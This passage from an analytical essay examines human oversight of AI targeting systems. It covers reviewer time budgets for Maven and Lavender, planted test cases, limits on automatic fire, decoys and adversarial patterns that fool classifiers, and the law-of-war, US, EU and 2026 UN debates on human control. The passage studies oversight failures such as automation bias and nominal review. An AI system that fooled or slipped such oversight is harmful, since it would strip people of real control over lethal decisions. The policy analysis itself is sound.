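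The number of errors is uncertain too. The Gettysburg targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and hit one, so a list of lost aircraft would include only one of the three mistakes. Errors on the ground are easier to miss. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, and the error at Minab became known because so many children died there. If a missile had struck an empty warehouse that the database described as a barracks, the error might never have been counted. One known error in 1,000 is therefore a minimum for that day and can't be used as an estimate.

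A list of famous accidents also omits the errors that people caught. In every case here, somebody could have stopped the attack and didn't. That doesn't show that human checks are useless, because the list would be the same even if operators had rejected 99 false alarms for each one they accepted. To learn how often review works, a military would have to record the targets that reviewers removed and the shots that crews held back, then find out which of those decisions were right.

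## What human oversight requires in practice and in law

A person who reviews a recommended target needs enough time, evidence that the classifier did not use, the skill to interpret it, and the power to refuse. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human review is only nominal in much AI-assisted targeting, because incentives, automation bias and opaque software undermine it.

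These conditions multiply. Of all the wrong nominations (targets that software proposes for attack), the share that review stops is

*t* × *i* × *k* × *r*

where *t* is the probability that the reviewer has time to examine the nomination, *i* the probability that the available evidence then shows the error, *k* the probability that the reviewer recognises it, and *r* the probability that a refusal holds. With invented values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, review stops 26 per cent of wrong nominations. Unlimited time would raise this only to 29 per cent. Better evidence, with *i* at 0.8, would raise it to 52 per cent.

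To check a classification, a reviewer needs evidence from a source the classification did not rely on. A heat reading can expose a decoy that looks real on video, and the website of the school in Minab could have contradicted the target database. The reviewer also needs to know what a launcher looks like and where the classifier tends to fail.

A reviewer's power to refuse a target depends on how much work refusing takes. Suppose approval takes one click, while refusal requires a written justification that takes 20 minutes. If reviewers have seven minutes per target, each refusal uses the time for almost three targets, and they soon learn to refuse less. An army can reverse this incentive by letting nominations expire unless a reviewer gives reasons for approving them.

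### Time for each target

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The reviews take 500 hours a day, so about 21 reviewers must be on duty around the clock. If each works 40 hours a week, the army needs 88 reviewers. With fewer, it can shorten the reviews or leave some nominations unreviewed.

| Reviewers on duty | Minutes for each of 1,000 nominations | Nominations reviewed in 30 minutes each |
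|---|---|---|
| 21 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 14 | 480 |
| 5 | 7 | 240 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 48 |

These figures hold only if nobody takes a break and nominations arrive evenly. If half the nominations arrive within six hours, even 21 reviewers have only about 15 minutes for each.

The best-known claim about Maven is that about 20 people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could match the efficiency of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The claim compares exercises with a war, and it measures output rather than the share of targets that were correct.

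If the output is the same, each target gets a hundredth of the staff time. Suppose the old cell spent ten person-hours on a target, including one spent checking whether the target was what it seemed. The new cell has six minutes. Even if software has taken over all the other work, checking has fallen from an hour to six minutes at most. So the claim is compatible with both a large gain in efficiency and a large loss of scrutiny. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, according to Probasco. With 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

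### Lavender

The most disputed reports of brief human review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to rate how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. He had interviewed six intelligence officers, who said the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. One said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the program right about 90 per cent of the time.

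The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reporting. The army and the officers disagree about what the software did. Their accounts of the checks conflict less directly, because the army described its rules and the officers described their practice. Time stamps and refusal rates from the approval system could settle how long the checks took, but neither is public.

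If the reported 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could check 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. But what the reviewers reportedly checked matters more than how long they took. Confirming that the target is a man catches an error only when the program has picked a woman, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve every civilian man on the list, however long each check took.

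### Procedures for review

A targeting staff could copy the cadets' experiment by hiding the software's label and score until the reviewer has committed to an answer. But a reviewer who sees only nominated objects already knows that the software classified them as targets, so the screen has to include some objects that it rejected. This also gives reviewers a chance to find targets that the software missed.

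A rule that every strike needs a second source helps only if that source has a different origin from the first. Reviewers at Minab apparently relied on the same database entry. The rule also means that an army will pass up some real targets. If it requires a heat reading, and one is available for only 60 per cent of objects, it gives up about seven of the 18 launchers that the classifier found in the earlier example. That loss is often acceptable in a planned strike, because the drone can come back.

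Limiting how many nominations the software passes to reviewers protects the time for each review. Five reviewers on duty around the clock, taking 30 minutes per nomination, can handle 240 a day, so the software should pass on no more than that. Somebody must decide how those 240 are chosen. Ranking by score alone would be a poor method, because good decoys score nearly as high as launchers and could fill the places.

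Planted test cases measure whether review works. The staff inserts nominations that it knows to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers approve. A block keeps these cases from ever reaching a weapon. Airport security does the same with software that inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of bags. If the staff plants 20 cases a day, it has 300 after 15 days. If reviewers approve 60 of them, they miss 20 per cent, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. Reviewing the planted cases takes ten hours a day. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a red team should build some of them as decoys. Planted cases also make errors frequent enough for reviewers to expect them, which should counter the complacency that a nearly perfect system encourages.

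Finally, the system should stop acting automatically when conditions fall outside the range in which it was tested. Testers can list the sensors, angles, weather and terrain they covered, and software can compare the current mission with that list. The overconfident Air Force program of 2021 would have failed this comparison because its sensor had changed.

An unexpectedly high number of alarms is another warning sign. In the launcher example, 1,000 objects without decoys produced 67 alarms, so 1,060 objects should produce about 71, with a standard deviation of eight. The 115 alarms after the decoys appeared are more than five standard deviations above that. The count alone doesn't distinguish decoys from extra launchers, but either is a reason for a person to look. An opponent who learns of the rule could put out decoys to get the system switched off, so the orders must also specify who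 takes over and how.

### When a missile leaves seconds

None of these procedures fits into the time a ship has to stop a missile. In September 2026, at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the delegate said that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully against threats that arrive within seconds.

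People can still decide beforehand where, when and against what the system may fire. Suppose 240 friendly and civil aircraft a day fly through the area a battery covers, spread evenly over the day, and the software mistakes one in 20,000 for a missile. If automatic fire is always on, the battery attacks a harmless aircraft about every 83 days. If it is on for one hour a day, in a sector with a tenth of the traffic, only one aircraft a day is exposed, and the expected interval between attacks on harmless aircraft rises to 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

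The limits reduce the danger by a factor of 240 whatever the true error rate is, which is valuable when deception or new conditions have made that rate unknown. If the rate were ten times as high, the unrestricted battery would attack a harmless aircraft about every eight days and the restricted one about every five and a half years. But the crew can't choose when an attack comes, and a short window or a narrow sector leaves the ship less protected outside it. Friendly aircraft may also crowd into the sector during an attack, as they did around the USS Gettysburg.

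A limit on target type works best when it uses a trait that harmless objects can't share. No airliner flies at the speed of a ballistic missile, so a minimum speed protects airliners even if the classifier fails. Slow attack drones fly at speeds similar to those of light aircraft, so a minimum speed can't separate them. A category as broad as the one that matched the British Tornado in 2003 gives no such protection either. A cap on the number of shots limits the damage from one false classification, but it leaves a ship exposed to the last missiles of a large salvo.

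In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target while they are using it, but it could be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. A tank's status is less likely to change after the person who set the weapon's limits has stopped watching. The restriction would not prevent a classifier from mistaking a bus for a tank.

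### Doubt, precautions and deception in the law of war

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, and a United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate telling the Geneva talks that Türkiye is not a party either. Many of the protocol's rules on attacks also bind non-parties as customary law, but governments disagree about which ones.

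Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has required US commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. None of these texts gives a percentage, so a lawyer can't derive a classifier's threshold from them.

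The legal presumption of civilian status restricts how a system may handle objects it cannot identify. A classifier needs an "unknown" result for objects missing from its list of categories, such as the fire engine, and the rest of the system has to treat those objects as civilian. Ralston's label "unknown, assume enemy" reverses this, which may be acceptable where only military aircraft fly but not under a civil air route. The presumption protects civilians, so it has little bearing on friendly fire between military aircraft. It also applies only if somebody has a doubt. At Minab, the record listed the site as a "naval facility" and confidence was high throughout, so the presumption in favour of schools apparently never applied.

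Article 57, on precautions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The United Kingdom's delegate cited this article in Geneva as a reason to centre the rules on human judgement about expected effects. Singapore's delegate added that the standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction.

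For a classifier, verification means that the screen should show how old the evidence is and where it came from, and that a recommendation can still be withdrawn after approval in light of new evidence. Technology also changes what is "feasible". If software can compare a target with last week's satellite image in a few seconds, a staff that skips the comparison will find it harder to claim that it did everything feasible. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for a staff that chose to plan 1,000 strikes for an opening day than for a crew that can't change when an incoming missile will arrive.

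Article 37 permits ruses but forbids perfidy. Ruses include camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. The standard example is pretending to be a civilian to get close enough to kill.

An inflatable decoy launcher in a field is lawful. If a crew holds fire on an explosive boat because it mistakes the dummies aboard for civilian fishermen, the attack looks like perfidy. Rockets under the tarpaulin of a civilian-looking lorry are harder to judge, because lawyers have to ask whether the disguise only hides the launcher or also serves an attack.

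A computed pattern that makes software overlook a launcher works like a camouflage net. A pattern that makes software label the launcher as an ambulance, while any person looking at it would still see a launcher, raises a new question. The enemy's weapon holds fire because the law protects ambulances, although no person believed there was one. Article 37 refers to the confidence of an adversary, and it is unclear whether an automatic label counts.

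Real civilians keep their protection even when one side commits perfidy. After several attacks from fishing boats, engineers could retrain a classifier to treat all fishing boats as suspect. It would detect more of the attackers, but it would also shift the risk to fishermen who have deceived nobody. The presumption of civilian status remains in force, so a better response is to look for evidence that distinguishes attackers from fishermen, such as a boat's closing rate, and to treat a suspicious label as a reason to look more closely.

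### The US directive and the EU AI Act

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take practicable countermeasures. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. These provisions provide much of what is needed when targets deceive: a red team, limits set in advance and a rule for stopping.

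Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, though they must still meet testing requirements. This second exemption reflects how little time such attacks leave to respond. But it covers the kind of defense in which Patriot systems and Aegis cruisers have shot down friendly and civil aircraft.

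Critics object that the directive governs only weapons and so leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven. Maven recommends a target, a person approves it, and a missile flies to fixed coordinates. Because no weapon in that chain selects a target by itself, the directive does not require anyone to show that reviewers have enough time or independent evidence. A defender of the directive can reply that it was written to secure a human decision, that the law of war applies to every strike anyway, and that a rule for all software behind a strike would cover maps and spreadsheets. A rule could avoid that last problem by covering only software that nominates or ranks targets. The first reply assumes that a formal approval is a real decision, and there is little reason to assume that when there are 1,000 nominations a day.

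The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it (Article 14). Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. The act sets no minimum time for a review.

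Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions for use to state the accuracy figures. These systems must also withstand attempts to manipulate them, including corrupted training data and inputs crafted to cause a wrong classification. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must reduce the risk that it will learn from its own biased output.

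Little of this applies to the classifiers that face the most deception. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, though an army could still copy Articles 14 and 15 into its own rules. Those articles don't cover most fraud and malware detectors either, because the act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and its preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

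### The experts' text on human control

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group agreed on a text on the night of 4–5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding.

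The wording on the human role in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems changed repeatedly. The draft of 18 December 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures such as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Under the draft, machine learning during a mission should not significantly change the mission's limits without human intervention. States should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", though the draft did not specify how.

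In the last week of talks, the chair reversed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed this because the old order could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one. The ICRC, whose position lay between the camps, said that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in each attack. It therefore considered the limits on area, duration and targets compulsory, while Canada did not consider the listed measures obligations that all had to be met.

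The chair later described the outcome to a preparatory meeting for the November conference. According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, the agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms the requirement but lists the references removed at the end, which covered design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text.

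The removal of reliability and predictability from the text matters most for classifiers. According to the ICRC, the July draft required states to ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable, which a state could hardly claim without measuring error rates. Another UN transcript shows that on 3 September the chair was still trying to save disputed terms, probably these, by explaining what they required. The agreed text still provides that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but that is a weaker basis for demanding error rates.

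The clause on automation bias may have survived. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards on bias in the draft of 3 September, though without saying which kind of bias. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. A duty to mitigate it "as much as possible" would do little to remove that threat unless states also measured how often their reviewers approve wrong targets.

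The text also shares the US directive's main gap. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Software that recommends targets to a person falls outside that description, even if the person looks at the recommendations only briefly.

### Two more years in Geneva

The convention's parties met on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Early on 21 November the conference instead gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument. Anews reports that the group can also recommend the instrument's legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports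 that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop".

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, since the parties have agreed to write a text but have not agreed to be bound by it.

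Supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its partners asked for a one-year negotiating mandate because they fear such weapons will become entrenched before rules exist. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Other counts are higher. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the ICRC counts 163 states behind a call to negotiate that an assembly committee approved in October 2026. Voting for a resolution in New York commits a government to less than agreeing to negotiate in Geneva, so the lower figure is probably the better measure of active support.

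The ICRC regretted the outcome and wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. In its working paper, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not risk unlawful attacks, because the law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. A classifier would have to recognise surrender, an intention that people express in many ways, often while still holding a weapon. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

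Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that it sees no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The United States rejects the term "human control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US delegates said that existing law does not require human control and that requiring it could restrict legitimate capabilities. They proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Türkiye accepted the experts' text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, and does not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding treaty.

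The rules on doubt, verification and proportionality already apply to any weapon, which gives some support to the claim that existing law is enough. But those rules don't specify how many errors are acceptable, how a state must test for them or how long a reviewer needs. The deleted words on reliability would have begun to answer these questions. If each state answers them alone and in secret, others can't tell whether it has done so.

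Reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a Guardian report, says that Russia led the opposition and that diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction, while US delegates looked for a way to reach agreement. The article is inconsistent about Europe, describing European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or open to one, then counting the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. China told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the convention and expected a mandate acceptable to all.

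Because the convention works by consensus, any one party can block the instrument in 2028 as well. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and keep the stronger wording on reliability and human control. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not bind three of the states most able to build such weapons.
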